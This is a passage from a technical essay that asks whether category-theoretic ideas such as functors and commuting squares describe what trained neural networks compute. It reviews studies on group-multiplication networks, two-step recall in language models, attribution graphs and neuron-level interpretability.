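The study also does not test composition. The change from a rock to a dog plus the change from a dog to a car always equals the change from a rock to a car, because these changes are differences between lists of numbers. Linear maps preserve sums, so the predicted changes also add up, whatever the brain or the network is like. Kamitani calls the categorical reading an "operational analogy". His study measures a commuting square on ordinarily trained networks, but it does not show that the brain or the network contains a functor.

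### Functors learned from multiplication tables

A network trained on a group has literally learned a functor if it computes with a representation of that group. A representation assigns a matrix to each element so that multiplying matrices corresponds to combining elements. This makes it a functor from the group, seen as a category with one object, to vector spaces and linear maps. The rotations through 30 degrees per hour on a clock are an example.

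The main studies date from 2023 and 2024 and concern very small networks. Nanda and colleagues had trained one to add numbers modulo 113, which is like adding hours on a 113-hour clock. *A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) explains what it learned. The network places each number on several circles, finds where the sum of the two inputs lies on each circle, and scores every possible answer by its distance from those points.

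On a 12-hour clock, one circle at 30 degrees per hour gives an answer that is d hours off a score of 2 cos(30d°). The right answer scores 2, only slightly more than the 1.73 for answers one hour off. A second circle at 150 degrees per hour adds 2 cos(150d°), which raises the right answer's score to 4 and leaves every other answer at 2 or less.

Chughtai and colleagues generalised this to any finite group. Their main example is the group of the 120 ways to rearrange five objects. The network has one hidden layer, receives two rearrangements a and b, and has to name their product ab. They propose that it works in three steps:

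1. Turn a and b into matrices ρ(a) and ρ(b).
2. Multiply them, which gives ρ(ab).
3. Score each possible answer c by the sum of the diagonal entries of ρ(ab)ρ(c⁻¹). This sum is largest when c is ab, because the product is then the identity matrix.

The input embeddings could have used 120 dimensions but used only 17. Sixteen hold the entries of a 4 × 4 matrix, and the last holds the sign of the rearrangement, which is +1 if it can be made with an even number of swaps and −1 otherwise. Removing the part of the hidden activations that corresponds to the 4 × 4 matrix ρ(ab) raised the network's loss from about 0.000002 to 7.55, worse than the 4.8 expected from guessing. Replacing the relevant neurons with the exact matrix entries lowered the loss by 70%.

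Chughtai and colleagues also projected the activations onto the space spanned by the entries of the correct matrices, then recovered the matrices from the result with a mean squared error below 10⁻⁸. The projection can leave only mixtures of those entries, so the low error is less impressive than it would otherwise be. The interventions are better evidence that the network uses the matrices.

The same method appeared in networks with two architectures trained on seven groups. But a group usually has several irreducible representations (those that do not split into smaller ones), and networks that differed only in their random starting weights often learned different ones. A researcher who finds a functor in one network therefore does not know which functor the next one will contain.

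### A rival explanation of the same networks

*Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (Stander, Yu and colleagues, 2023) trained networks with the same architecture on the same task and reached a different conclusion. Each rearrangement can be pictured as moving five people between five chairs. A typical neuron receives two numbers. One depends on where the first rearrangement sends the person in chair 5, and the other depends on which chair's occupant the second rearrangement sends to chair 1.

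| Chair | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First rearrangement sends the person in chair 5 here | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Second rearrangement sends the person here to chair 1 | 4 | 2 | 0 | −2 | −4 |

The numbers cancel if and only if both refer to the same chair, in which case the two rearrangements together move someone from chair 5 to chair 1. The neuron also outputs zero when the total is negative, so the network needs another neuron with the signs reversed. There are 25 such checks, one for each pair of chairs, and together they identify the product. Stander and colleagues describe a circuit in which no step multiplies matrices. They call it a coset circuit because the rearrangements that pass a given check form a coset.

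Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, compared the explanations by turning them into proofs. A small network's accuracy can be found by trying all 14,400 pairs of inputs, but if an explanation is right, a program should be able to use it to guarantee a certain accuracy with less work. Their program builds an idealised network from the explanation, calculates how far the right answer leads in it, and calculates the most the real network could differ from it. If the right answer leads by 10 and the difference is at most 6, the real network must also be right.

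Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks on the rearrangements of five objects. The coset explanation never guaranteed an accuracy above 0%. Their own explanation guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of the networks, and computing this guarantee took about a third of the time needed to try every input. It guaranteed nothing for roughly half of the networks, many of which had a different structure from the one it describes.

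This explanation combines the two earlier ones. The 4 × 4 matrices permute five evenly spaced vectors in four-dimensional space, just as the rearrangements permute five chairs. Each neuron measures the position of one of these vectors. Its value therefore depends on the matrices and is the same for all rearrangements that send its vector to the same place, which is the coset pattern. Both earlier teams described single neurons correctly, but neither fully explained how the neurons work together.

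Wu and colleagues warn that a guarantee of 0% is not strong evidence against an explanation, because the same explanation might yield a better proof. The earlier causal evidence was not decisive either, because Wu and colleagues got results in the same direction when they repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network that the coset explanation could not describe.

They also found that the trained networks approximately satisfy a commuting square. Let f(z | x, y) be the score the network gives to answer z on inputs x and y. For any group elements g and h,

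f(z | gx, yh) = f(g⁻¹zh⁻¹ | x, y).

Relabelling the inputs and then running the network gives the same scores as running it and then relabelling the answers. Any network that always answers correctly satisfies this for its top answer, since the product of gx and yh is g(xy)h, but here the scores of the wrong answers also follow the rule. A convolutional layer satisfies an equation like this whatever its weights, but nothing in this architecture imposes one, so this one results from training.

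### Predicting the representation before training

In *Grokking as a Subspace Search*, Jeong, Kim and Hwang (2026) calculated in advance where training would lead, whereas the earlier studies examined networks after training. Grokking occurs when a network memorises its training examples quickly but learns the general rule much later. On the rearrangements of five objects, their networks had memorised the training examples by step 400, but the median network reached 95% accuracy on new pairs only at step 64,050.

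Jeong and colleagues look for subspaces of the 120-dimensional input space that fit the task. They prove that a subspace respects relabelling on both sides only if it consists of complete irreducible representations. These representations must also be faithful, meaning that different rearrangements get different matrices. The two smallest subspaces that meet these conditions have 16 dimensions each.

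At random weights, about 13% of the embedding lies in such a subspace. After ordinary training, the median was 90.5%. The random weights give the group result an untrained baseline, which Kamitani's study lacked. However, eight of the twenty networks ended with only 33–57% in the subspace and still learned the rule.

The study also shows why a functor can be useless to a network. The sign representation is a valid functor, but it discards information, as does the functor on the clock that sends every hour to "do not rotate". It keeps only whether a permutation is even or odd. A network that receives only the signs of its inputs can compute the sign of the product, which leaves 60 possible answers, so it is right at most one time in 60. Jeong and colleagues calculated such limits for 163 combinations of task, group and representation. No trained network exceeded the limit for its own test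 data.

To test the subspace's role further, they confined some networks to it. These networks learned the rule within 150 steps, while networks confined to a random 16-dimensional subspace could not even fit the training examples. In other runs, they paused ordinary training and rotated the embeddings towards the subspace, which made the networks learn the rule 2.4 times sooner, compared with 1.1 times for an equally large rotation towards a random subspace.

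This is good evidence that ordinary training can produce a functor, and the researchers predicted which kind before training began. They based the prediction on representation theory, which is older than category theory, and did not need category theory to make it. The prediction also depends on an unusually tidy task, in which every input is a separate label for a group element. Jeong and colleagues note that the construction does not apply if an ordinary encoder processes the inputs first, and that the subspace is undefined for tasks without algebraic structure.

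### Two-step questions in language models

The tasks language models perform rarely involve a group, but they often require composing functions. If f maps a book to its author and g maps a person to their birth year, the answer to "In what year was the author of book x born?" is g(f(x)). When x is *The Boy in the Striped Pyjamas*, f(x) is John Boyne and g(f(x)) is 1971.

*How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (Khandelwal and Pavlick, 2025) tested 18 tasks of this kind, including translation, arithmetic and factual recall. Each prompt contained ten inputs with their final answers, followed by a new input. Depending on the task, the 3-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 failed on 20–100% of the combined questions whose two steps it could answer separately.

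On four of the tasks, this failure rate fell from 72% for the smallest Llama 3 model to 39% for the largest, which has 405 billion parameters. Models that reason before answering failed less often. For example, the rate was 18% for OpenAI's o4-mini, compared with 49% for GPT-4o, which does not reason first. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier.

These failures show that a model's answer to a combined question is not always the combination of its answers to the two parts. But the composition test concerns maps between activations, not outputs.

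Khandelwal and Pavlick also looked inside the models with the logit lens, which converts the activations at each layer into a ranking of possible output words, as if that layer were the last. When a model had to give the Spanish word for the opposite of an English word, the English opposite usually rose in the ranking before the Spanish answer did. When it had to give the birth year of a film's director, the director's name did not show up, even if the answer was right.

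They scored each example by the best rank that an intermediate answer reached, with 1 for first place, 0.5 for second and 0.1 for tenth. The score was below 0.1 or at least 0.5 in 82% of examples, so most examples either clearly showed the intermediate step or hardly showed it. The logit lens can miss information that a model stores in another form, but another decoding method and an intervention experiment supported the same distinction.

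Whether the director's name appears does not determine whether the model has a functor, because the functor equation does not require the model to carry out the two steps one after the other. A model can satisfy the equation while going straight from the film to the year, or violate it even though the director's name appears on the way.

### Relations as maps

A composition test on such questions would need a map for each relation. Hernandez and colleagues found in a 2024 study, cited by Khandelwal and Pavlick, that a linear map can closely approximate several layers of a language model's computation for some relations between a subject and an object. One could fit such a map from books to authors, another from authors to birth years, and a third directly from books to their authors' birth years, and then compare the third with the product of the first two.

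Khandelwal and Pavlick fitted an even simpler map, a translation, which adds the same vector to every input. Adding this vector to the model's embedding of the input should give a result close to the vector that the model uses to produce the answer. They fitted the translation on 100 examples per task and tested it on the rest. On tasks where the translation worked well, the model tended to show less of the intermediate answer (r² = 0.65). Correlations were similarly strong in four other models. The calculation for Llama 3 covers only 12 tasks, because the model solved too few examples of the other six, so it is suggestive rather than precise.

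They did not multiply maps for separate steps, and those maps could not be composed as they stand. The map for "author" ends in the space of output vectors, while the map for "birth year" starts in the space of input embeddings. To compose them, a researcher would have to choose a layer where both steps start and end, or fit another map from the output space back to the input space.

### Adding and subtracting activations

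In word embeddings, the vector for "king" minus the vector for "man" plus the vector for "woman" lies close to the vector for "queen". This well-known property can be read as a commuting square. Changing "man" to "woman" corresponds to adding a fixed vector, and the square commutes if adding the same vector to the one for "king" gives the vector for "queen". This condition is the naturality equation, with vector addition as the map on activations.

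Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested this in four language models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. A natural language autoencoder consists of a verbaliser, which describes activations in words, and a reconstructor, which estimates the activations from the description. For each of 30,176 analogies about capitals, currencies, past tenses and other subjects, the researchers added and subtracted the activations for three of the words and checked whether the verbaliser's description of the result contained the fourth.

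For activations taken at the position of the word itself, 80–87% of the descriptions named the right fourth word. The descriptions often contained the two added words but almost never the subtracted one ("man" in the example).

The verbaliser might have named "queen" only because it associates "queen" with "king". To rule this out, Blasi Núñez and colleagues selected the analogies for which the activations for "king" alone never produced "queen". The combined activations still produced the right word in 77–82% of descriptions. At later positions in the prompt, the result passed this check only in the largest model. The check is close to Sun's recommended comparison between changed and unchanged activations.

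The evidence is indirect because it depends on the verbaliser, which may be able to complete an analogy from a mixture of related concepts. Measuring the distance between the combined activations and the model's own activations for "queen" would test the equation directly. Blasi Núñez and colleagues instead wanted to know whether they could trust descriptions of the difference between a model and its fine-tuned version, so it mattered whether the descriptions responded sensibly to subtraction.

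They describe the verbalisations as compositional, but the experiment is closer to a naturality test than a composition test. If every change corresponds to adding a vector, two changes in a row correspond to adding two vectors, and the total is the same however one groups them. It is uncertain whether the same vector works for different words.

### Which tests have reached language models

The table compares the tests for a categorical account with the closest measurements on language models.

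| Test | Closest measurement on a language model | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Composition | Khandelwal and Pavlick compare answers to combined questions with answers to each step | whether the product of two fitted maps equals the map for both steps |
| Naturality | Blasi Núñez and colleagues apply the same change to different words | how far apart the two routes end, and whether an untrained model does as well |
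| Replacing parts | interchange interventions replace the value of a chosen variable | whether simple programs can replace all the parts at once |
| New combinations | accuracy on combined questions | whether an account of the parts predicts the activations or the model's mistakes |
| Same budget | none in these studies | whether a team using category theory would find anything that another team misses |

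Kamitani's score could be adapted to language models without brain recordings. A researcher could compare two language models, replace the changes between pictures with changes in a sentence's tense or number, and repeat the measurement with random weights. The multiplication tables suggest a stricter version, in which the researcher also calculates the expected maps before looking at the activations. This is possible only for parts of language with a known algebraic structure, such as days of the week or months of the year.

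## Circuit and feature analysis under the same tests

Most of what researchers know about the internals of language models comes from circuit and feature analysis, which has to meet the same tests as a categorical account. Few of its experiments follow those tests exactly, but several come close. In the best known of these, a model answers a two-step question, and the result can be described as either a circuit or a categorical diagram.

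### From Dallas to Austin

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model that Anthropic released in October 2024. The model completes the sentence "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It might work out that Dallas is in Texas and then recall the capital of Texas, or it might have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin from similar sentences in its training data.

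To find out, the researchers drew an attribution graph. Its features come from a cross-layer transcoder, which approximates all the model's feed-forward layers. Each of the 30 million features reads the activations at one layer and can contribute to the output of every later one. The approximation is imperfect, so the graph also has error nodes, which represent the difference between the transcoder's output and that of the feed-forward layers and have no interpretation.

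Lindsey and colleagues sorted the most important features into groups by hand. In simplified form, the graph has these connections:

- "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features.
- "Capital" features activate "say a capital" features, which promote the names of capitals.
- The "Texas" and "say a capital" features together activate features that promote "Austin".

There is also a shortcut from Dallas to Austin that does not pass through Texas.

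The graph describes the replacement model, so the researchers intervened in the original model. Inhibiting the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features but left "say a capital" largely unaffected, and the model named other state capitals. Inhibiting the "capital" features weakened "say a capital" and left "Texas" largely unchanged. Inhibiting "say a capital" itself made the model give an answer that was not a capital.

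They also asked the same question about Oakland and found a group of "California" features. When they inhibited the "Texas" features in the Dallas question and activated the "California" ones, the model answered "Sacramento". Swapping in other places also worked, although some that are not US states needed stronger activation.

This swap is better evidence than a high score from a flexible alignment map. Nobody fitted the "California" features to make the model say "Sacramento", since they came from a different prompt and from a dictionary trained only to imitate the feed-forward layers. The researchers also fixed the labels and groups before measuring any effects, though they chose by hand which features to group and how strongly to intervene on them.

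*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the study on Llama 3.1 8B without a learned dictionary. Arora, Wu and colleagues traced the circuit through the neurons of the feed-forward layers and found 257 with high attribution scores. They picked 23 of these neurons that had especially meaningful descriptions, and the 23 fell into the same six groups that Lindsey and colleagues had found. Suppressing the "Texas" neurons made the model name the capitals of other states. But changing the strength of the "state" neurons did not change the model's top answer, so this group's role remains unconfirmed.

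Arora and colleagues then changed the strength of a single "say a capital" neuron on 50 questions of this kind. For most of the questions, this could make the model answer with the state instead of the capital ("Texas" rather than "Austin"). The model therefore uses at least one component in the same way for many cities, which an attribution graph for one prompt cannot show.

### The same question as a string diagram

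In the compositional models of Gauderis and colleagues, the Dallas question becomes a diagram with two wires entering at the bottom, one for the city and one for the word "capital". The city wire runs into a box S, which finds the state. Beside it, the other wire runs into a box K, which works out what kind of answer the question needs. Wires from S and K lead into a third box, L, which looks up the answer:

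answer = L(S(city), K(word)).

So S turns Dallas into Texas, K turns "capital" into a request for a capital, and L turns the two into Austin.

To make this a claim about the network, someone has to find pieces s, k and l of the network that correspond to the boxes, and alignment maps τ that translate activations into cities, states, requests and answers. The square for S commutes if

τ(s(a)) = S(τ(a)),

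where a is the pattern of activations for a city. For Dallas, both routes should end at Texas. The square for L commutes if

τ(l(b, r)) = L(τ(b), τ(r)),

where b is the pattern for a state and r the pattern for a request. Replacing Texas with California tests this square for a single value of b. Looking up the capital of California gives Sacramento, and so does running the network on the California pattern.

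The diagram's equations have to hold for every city and every state, whereas the attribution graph covers one prompt, so anyone who proposes the diagram is committed to more predictions.

| Prediction | Example | Result in the two Dallas studies |
|---|---|---|
| Boxes side by side do not affect each other | inhibiting "Dallas" leaves the request for a capital unchanged | largely true in Claude 3.5 Haiku |
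| The answer depends on the city only through the state | replacing Texas with California gives Sacramento | true for several places, but there is also a shortcut |
| All cities share the same second step | one component affects the answer for every city | true of one neuron on most of 50 questions |
| The source of the state does not matter | the Texas pattern from a question about Houston works in the question about Dallas | not reported |
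| The first relation can change while the second step stays the same | "the state containing the Alamo" also leads to Texas, and the same map then gives Austin | not reported |
| The request can change while the first step stays the same | with California in place of Texas, "largest city" gives Los Angeles | not reported |
| Fitted maps compose | the map from city to state, followed by the map from state to capital, equals the map from city to capital | not reported |
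| Mistakes carry over | a model that places Kansas City, Missouri, in Kansas answers "Topeka" | not reported |

Many researchers study two-step recall, so others may have tested some of the last five predictions. Khandelwal and Pavlick came close to testing the one about fitted maps, but they did not multiply maps for separate steps.

Changing the first relation would be a particularly useful experiment. A researcher could collect many descriptions of states, such as "the state containing Dallas", "the state containing the Alamo" and "the state where Lyndon Johnson was born", fit a map from the state's activations to the answer using only one kind of description, and then apply the map to the others. If the map worked equally well for all of them, the second step would be a reusable box. If it failed, the model might have a different pattern for Texas in each context, even though every attribution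 graph would contain a group labelled "Texas".

The same features may not appear in every question about Texas. One of the "Texas" features in the Dallas graph is active on text about law and government in Texas, which fits a question about a capital, but it might be absent in a question about the state's rivers.

The network's direct path from the city to the answer is also a problem for the diagram, where the city affects the answer only through the state. The extra path breaks Lorenz and Tull's rule about paths, so the three boxes cannot be an exact component-level abstraction of the network. Adding a fourth box from the city to the answer would repair the diagram, but the result of the swap would no longer be guaranteed.

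Suppose the two-step path adds 6 points to the capital it favours, and the shortcut adds 2 points to Austin. After the swap, Sacramento has 6 points and Austin has 2, so the model answers "Sacramento". If the two-step path added 3 points and the shortcut added 4, the model would still answer "Austin", even though it had computed the state. The weights on an attribution graph's edges can help distinguish these cases. A diagram can do so only if someone specifies the functions in its boxes.

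None of the predictions requires category theory, because a programmer who wrote S, K and L as three ordinary functions would expect the same results. The diagram is useful here mainly because it shows that a label such as "Texas" implies something about prompts nobody has tried.

### Replacing every part at once

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) measured how well the method behind the Dallas graph works in general. In their hardest check, they replaced all the feed-forward layers of an 18-layer language model with transcoder features. To leave out easy cases, they used prompts where the original model predicts the right next token with less than 80% confidence. The replacement model, with 10 million features, had the same most likely next token as the original on half of the prompts.

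This check is still less demanding than replacing every part with a program based on its description. The features keep their exact learned strengths and directions, which a label such as "Texas" leaves out, and the attention layers are unchanged. But it is more demanding than changing one group of features, because each layer receives the errors of all the layers before it.

For a single prompt, the error nodes make the output match exactly, so the match is no evidence that the explanation is right. Ameisen and colleagues therefore use two scores to measure how much of the graph depends on error nodes. The completeness score gives partial credit at each important node for the inputs that features account for. The replacement score counts only influence that traces all the way back to the words of the prompt. For example, if an output depends equally on two features, and one of them gets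 half its input from an error node, the replacement score is 0.75.

A representative graph had a completeness score of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61. An older design that trains a separate transcoder for each layer scored 0.78 and 0.37. So the older design accounts for nearly as many individual inputs but breaks many more complete paths.

The graphs also predict the effects of interventions fairly well. One feature's influence on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of switching off the first feature in the real model. The researchers also made the same change in the real model and in the replacement model built for that prompt. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions (cosine similarity of about 0.8), but the normalised squared error was already about 0.4. The differences grew over later layers, and larger dictionaries gave larger errors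 in the size of the effects.

Some of the checks are easier to pass than they look. Lindsey and colleagues hold activations at their changed values up to a chosen layer, so the direct effects on features before that layer automatically agree with the graph. They therefore give most weight to changes in the model's output, such as the answer "Sacramento".

"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" estimates that attribution graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts tried. The published examples are the successes, and even those capture only a small fraction of what the model does. The paper found features for planned words in only about half of the rhyming poems it examined. The model may plan only some of the time, or the transcoder may lack features for the other planned words.

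Addition gives an example of connections between features that hold across many prompts. The prompt-independent weights between features are usually hard to interpret because unrelated features interfere. But when Ameisen and colleagues looked only at features active on sums of two numbers below 100, most of the connections made sense. For 36 + 59, some features detect that one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, and promote answers that end in 5. Others promote answers of roughly the right size. These features are closer to the reusable boxes of a string diagram than the features in the Dallas graph are, but together they look more like a collection of rules of thumb than a single procedure.

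The method has also spread beyond Anthropic. According to an article on Neuronpedia, a platform for interpretability research, several groups have reimplemented it, and a public library supports small open models such as Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B.

### Predicting mistakes from a circuit

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tried to make circuits simpler. They trained small language models on Python code and, after each training step, set all but the largest weights to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand is nonzero.

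They tested the models on 20 simple tasks, each with two possible next tokens. For every task, they looked for the smallest circuit that still did well when they fixed all the other nodes at their average activations. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models (models with ordinary nonzero weights) with comparable overall performance. Removing only the circuit severely damaged performance on the task.

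One circuit, with 12 nodes and 9 edges, closes quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. An early layer computes two signals. The first is positive for both kinds of mark, and the second is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second signal from there.

Another circuit determines whether to close a list with one bracket or two. One attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far, and a second head tests whether the average is above a threshold. This method should fail on long lists. Two open brackets give an average of 0.2 among 10 tokens but only 0.05 among 40, which is less than the 0.1 from a single bracket among 10 tokens.

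The full model did make this mistake, closing one bracket instead of two on long nested lists. Dense models of similar ability failed in the same way. Gao and colleagues could also cause the opposite error in the sparse model by adding unmatched brackets in a comment before a simple list.

This is one of the best results for circuit analysis on the test of new combinations. The predictions of the model's mistakes came from knowing how its parts work together. Neither the correct rule for brackets nor the model's good performance on short lists would have predicted them.

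Gao and colleagues analysed only three circuits by hand, chosen because they looked simple, and each took about a day. Even these circuits are not isolated. The main channels of the bracket circuit have 283 edges to other parts of the network, and components left out of the simplified description add another 1,217. In the circuit for quotation marks, only some nodes have the same meaning in all of the training data.

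A more serious obstacle is that weight-sparse models take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of the same ability. The researchers do not expect them ever to match the best models, and have struggled to scale them beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights without losing interpretability.

They therefore also tried to connect a sparse model to an existing dense one by training it together with bridges, which translate activations from one model to the other before each attention and feed-forward layer. Part of the training objective encourages mixtures of the two models to give the same output as the dense model alone. This pushes a square to commute at each layer, meaning that translating and then running the sparse layer should give the same result as running the dense layer and then translating.

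On the quotation task, Gao and colleagues changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the dense model. The dense model then became much more likely to close a double quotation with a single mark. A similar experiment, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect. The researchers call these results preliminary. Because training pushes the squares to commute, a good match shows that the sparse model is a useful stand-in, but not that the dense model already had the same simple parts.

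A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), examined single weights. A substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in these models could each be explained on their own, which was not true of the dense models used for comparison. Such weights could serve as the smallest boxes in a diagram, although one weight can still play different roles in different circuits.

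### Single neurons return

Learned dictionaries became popular because neurons seemed uninterpretable. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* cites two results from 2023. An OpenAI project found that only about 1.7% of neurons were interpretable by its most generous measure, and the median neuron in a small Anthropic model scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability.

Arora and colleagues argue that researchers who had compared neurons with dictionaries measured the neurons in the wrong place. Those researchers used the output of a feed-forward layer, where many neurons' contributions are already mixed together. Measuring the neurons' own activations instead gave circuits about 100 times smaller.

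The main task was to choose a verb that agrees with its subject, as in "The parents are". Faithfulness is the share of the model's preference for the right verb that the circuit preserves. Suppose the model favours "are" over "is" by 5 points normally, and by 1 point when all its neurons are fixed at their averages. If the preference is 4.6 points when only the circuit's neurons work normally, the faithfulness is (4.6 − 1) / (5 − 1) = 0.9. With a better attribution method, about 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness, so neurons did as well as features from sparse autoencoders.

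In October 2026, Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, made a stronger claim. He counts a neuron's positive and negative activations separately and calls each a pole. In a preliminary check of Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of the poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% were not yet understood. He admits that these figures depend on the cutoff for ignoring weak activations and on what counts as one job.

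Cammarata thinks much of the remaining confusion comes from neurons that extend an old function to related cases. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last stages would conclude that the neuron had two unrelated functions.

Another explanation is that a neuron can respond to unrelated inputs but always contribute the same thing to the output. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that promotes the word "John" both in text about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and in text about the author of the fourth Gospel. In Shone and Dunlap's samples, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of cases or fewer. They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires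 changing many neurons, although most of those neurons represent something related to the fact.

These results could also help a categorical account. If the boxes are single neurons, researchers can identify them without an alignment map, so the theorem about unrestricted maps does not apply to that step. Researchers would still have to decide which neurons belong together. Arora and colleagues say that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

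Larger models may make this harder. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, measured how many neurons a model needs for each token. The model sends every token to a few of its many feed-forward blocks. Keeping only the 320 most active of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen blocks raised the model's loss by just 2.9%.

In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, the LessWrong contributor inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models, with 270 million to 35 billion parameters, needed when each was allowed the same rise in loss. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has so many more neurons that it still needed about 20 times as many for each token. The number of parts that matter can therefore grow with model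 size, even though each part may be easy to label.

### When simple baselines do better

A good explanation should also be useful, and sparse autoencoders have often disappointed on this test. In tests by Google DeepMind in 2025, they performed worse than linear probes, which find the direction in the activations that best separates labelled examples. *Methodological disaster zone*, a commentary on a rap about interpretability research, mentions that sparse autoencoders do worse than even simple baselines on AxBench, a benchmark for detecting concepts and steering models.

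Part of the reason is that a probe is trained on labeled examples of the one concept it has to detect, while an autoencoder is trained to reconstruct activations and may not have a feature that matches the concept exactly. But a probe can detect only concepts that someone thought to label. Lindsey and colleagues expect that the hardest step will often be thinking of the right hypothesis, and they value attribution graphs mainly for suggesting mechanisms that nobody had guessed.

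Single neurons have a similar record. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap found that neurons generally detect harmful text better than keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering with neurons works about as well as steering with trained methods. Neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models, which is closer to the kind of discovery that would justify the effort.

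The choice of dictionary also affects the explanation. Ameisen and colleagues compared two types of transcoder on the incomplete analogy "Zagreb is to Croatia as Copenhagen is to". With one transcoder per layer, the graph contained a path of seven "Copenhagen" features, whereas the cross-layer version merged them into features at the first layer. The shorter graph is easier to read, but the longer one showed "Copenhagen" and "Denmark" features strengthening each other in turn. If the real model does this, the shorter graph leaves out part of the mechanism.

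Increasing the size of a dictionary can split one feature into several narrower ones, so two features with different labels may belong to the same mechanism. A categorical diagram with these features as its boxes could then show one mechanism as several boxes.

### Dead salmon and narrow prompts

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis that did not correct for the large number of comparisons found parts of its brain that seemed to respond to the photographs. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) warns that interpretability has the same problem. Probes, sparse autoencoders and even causal analyses can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights.

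Random weights can preserve structure that is already in the text, as they did with the circle of hues, so finding a feature that responds to French words does not show that training produced it. Méloux and colleagues recommend treating every explanation as a statistical estimate and testing it against specific alternatives. This criticism applies much less to the swap from Texas to California, because an untrained model has not learned any capitals. It would output "Sacramento" only by chance, or if someone had fitted the intervention to produce that answer.

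A circuit can also depend on the prompts used to find it. The standard circuit for indirect object identification, the task with Juana and Kristi, had a reported faithfulness of 87%. But the post *transformer circuit faithfulness metrics are not robust* shows that this score changes with the order of the names. It is higher for "Kristi and Juana … Kristi gave it to" than for "Juana and Kristi … Kristi gave it to", although the answer is "Juana" in both.

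The score also depends on how researchers switch off the rest of the model. They replace activations with averages over a sample of other prompts, and larger samples give higher scores. A sample of only about four prompts reproduced the 87% figure. Because the score depends on both the circuit and the test used, comparing it with a score from another study could be misleading.

The same worry applies to the new results on neurons. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, praises the work at Goodfire but notes that interpretability is supposed to explain and anticipate unexpected behaviour, including in situations unlike the training data. Clear labels on ordinary text may not be enough for that. The bracket experiment is encouraging because Gao and colleagues found the failures by testing inputs outside the range where the model did well.

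Shared benchmarks make some comparisons fairer. *MIB* (2025), the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, covers four tasks and five models. One part compares methods for finding the components and connections that matter most for a task, and the other compares methods for finding particular causal variables. Among the attribution methods tested, the one that Arora and colleagues use performed best. Such a result shows that a method finds important components, but not that anyone has correctly described what those components do.

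### What the same budget buys

No team has compared circuit analysis with category theory under equal resources. The closest comparison within circuit analysis is by Arora and colleagues, who tested neurons and sparse autoencoders on the same task and compared circuits of the same size. The neurons did equally well and didn't require training a dictionary.

That result leaves open whether neurons can replace cross-layer transcoders. Ameisen and colleagues found that transcoders beat neurons on all their measures, but the researchers had set weakly active neurons to zero. Arora and colleagues object that the right comparison would run the same tracing method on all the neurons. But their own comparison used sparse autoencoders, not cross-layer transcoders.

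Working time is easier to estimate. With a trained transcoder, Lindsey and colleagues usually understood the overall picture of a graph within one to two hours, not counting further checks. They believe the method revealed mechanisms they would not have guessed, but they did not write down predictions in advance or run a blinded comparison. A fair test of category theory could start from such a graph and have one team derive further predictions from a diagram.

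The table's row for categorical accounts covers only studies that took their question from category theory. Researchers have applied causal abstraction without category theory to larger models, including Llama 3.1 8B in the search for a carry.

| Approach | Unit of analysis | Method of discovery | Standard of success | Largest model in these studies | Known failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution graphs | features active on one prompt | train a transcoder and trace contributions | interventions change the output as predicted | Claude 3.5 Haiku | satisfying insight on only about a quarter of prompts |
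| Sparse autoencoders | directions in a learned dictionary | train an auxiliary network on activations | accurate reconstruction from a few readable features | Gemma 2 9B | worse than simple baselines at detection |
| Weight-sparse transformers | neurons, channels and single weights | train a new model and prune it for each task | a small circuit that is necessary and sufficient | tens of millions of nonzero weights | 100 to 1,000 times the computing cost |
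| Single neurons | neurons or their poles | study what activates a neuron and what it contributes | one clear job that predicts its activity and effects | models with trillions of parameters | too many neurons in each circuit |
| Categorical accounts | boxes and wires | choose a diagram or a set of changes and fit maps | maps compose and squares commute | image networks such as ViT-B/16 | flexible maps can fit any algorithm |

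## Why language-model researchers seldom use category theory

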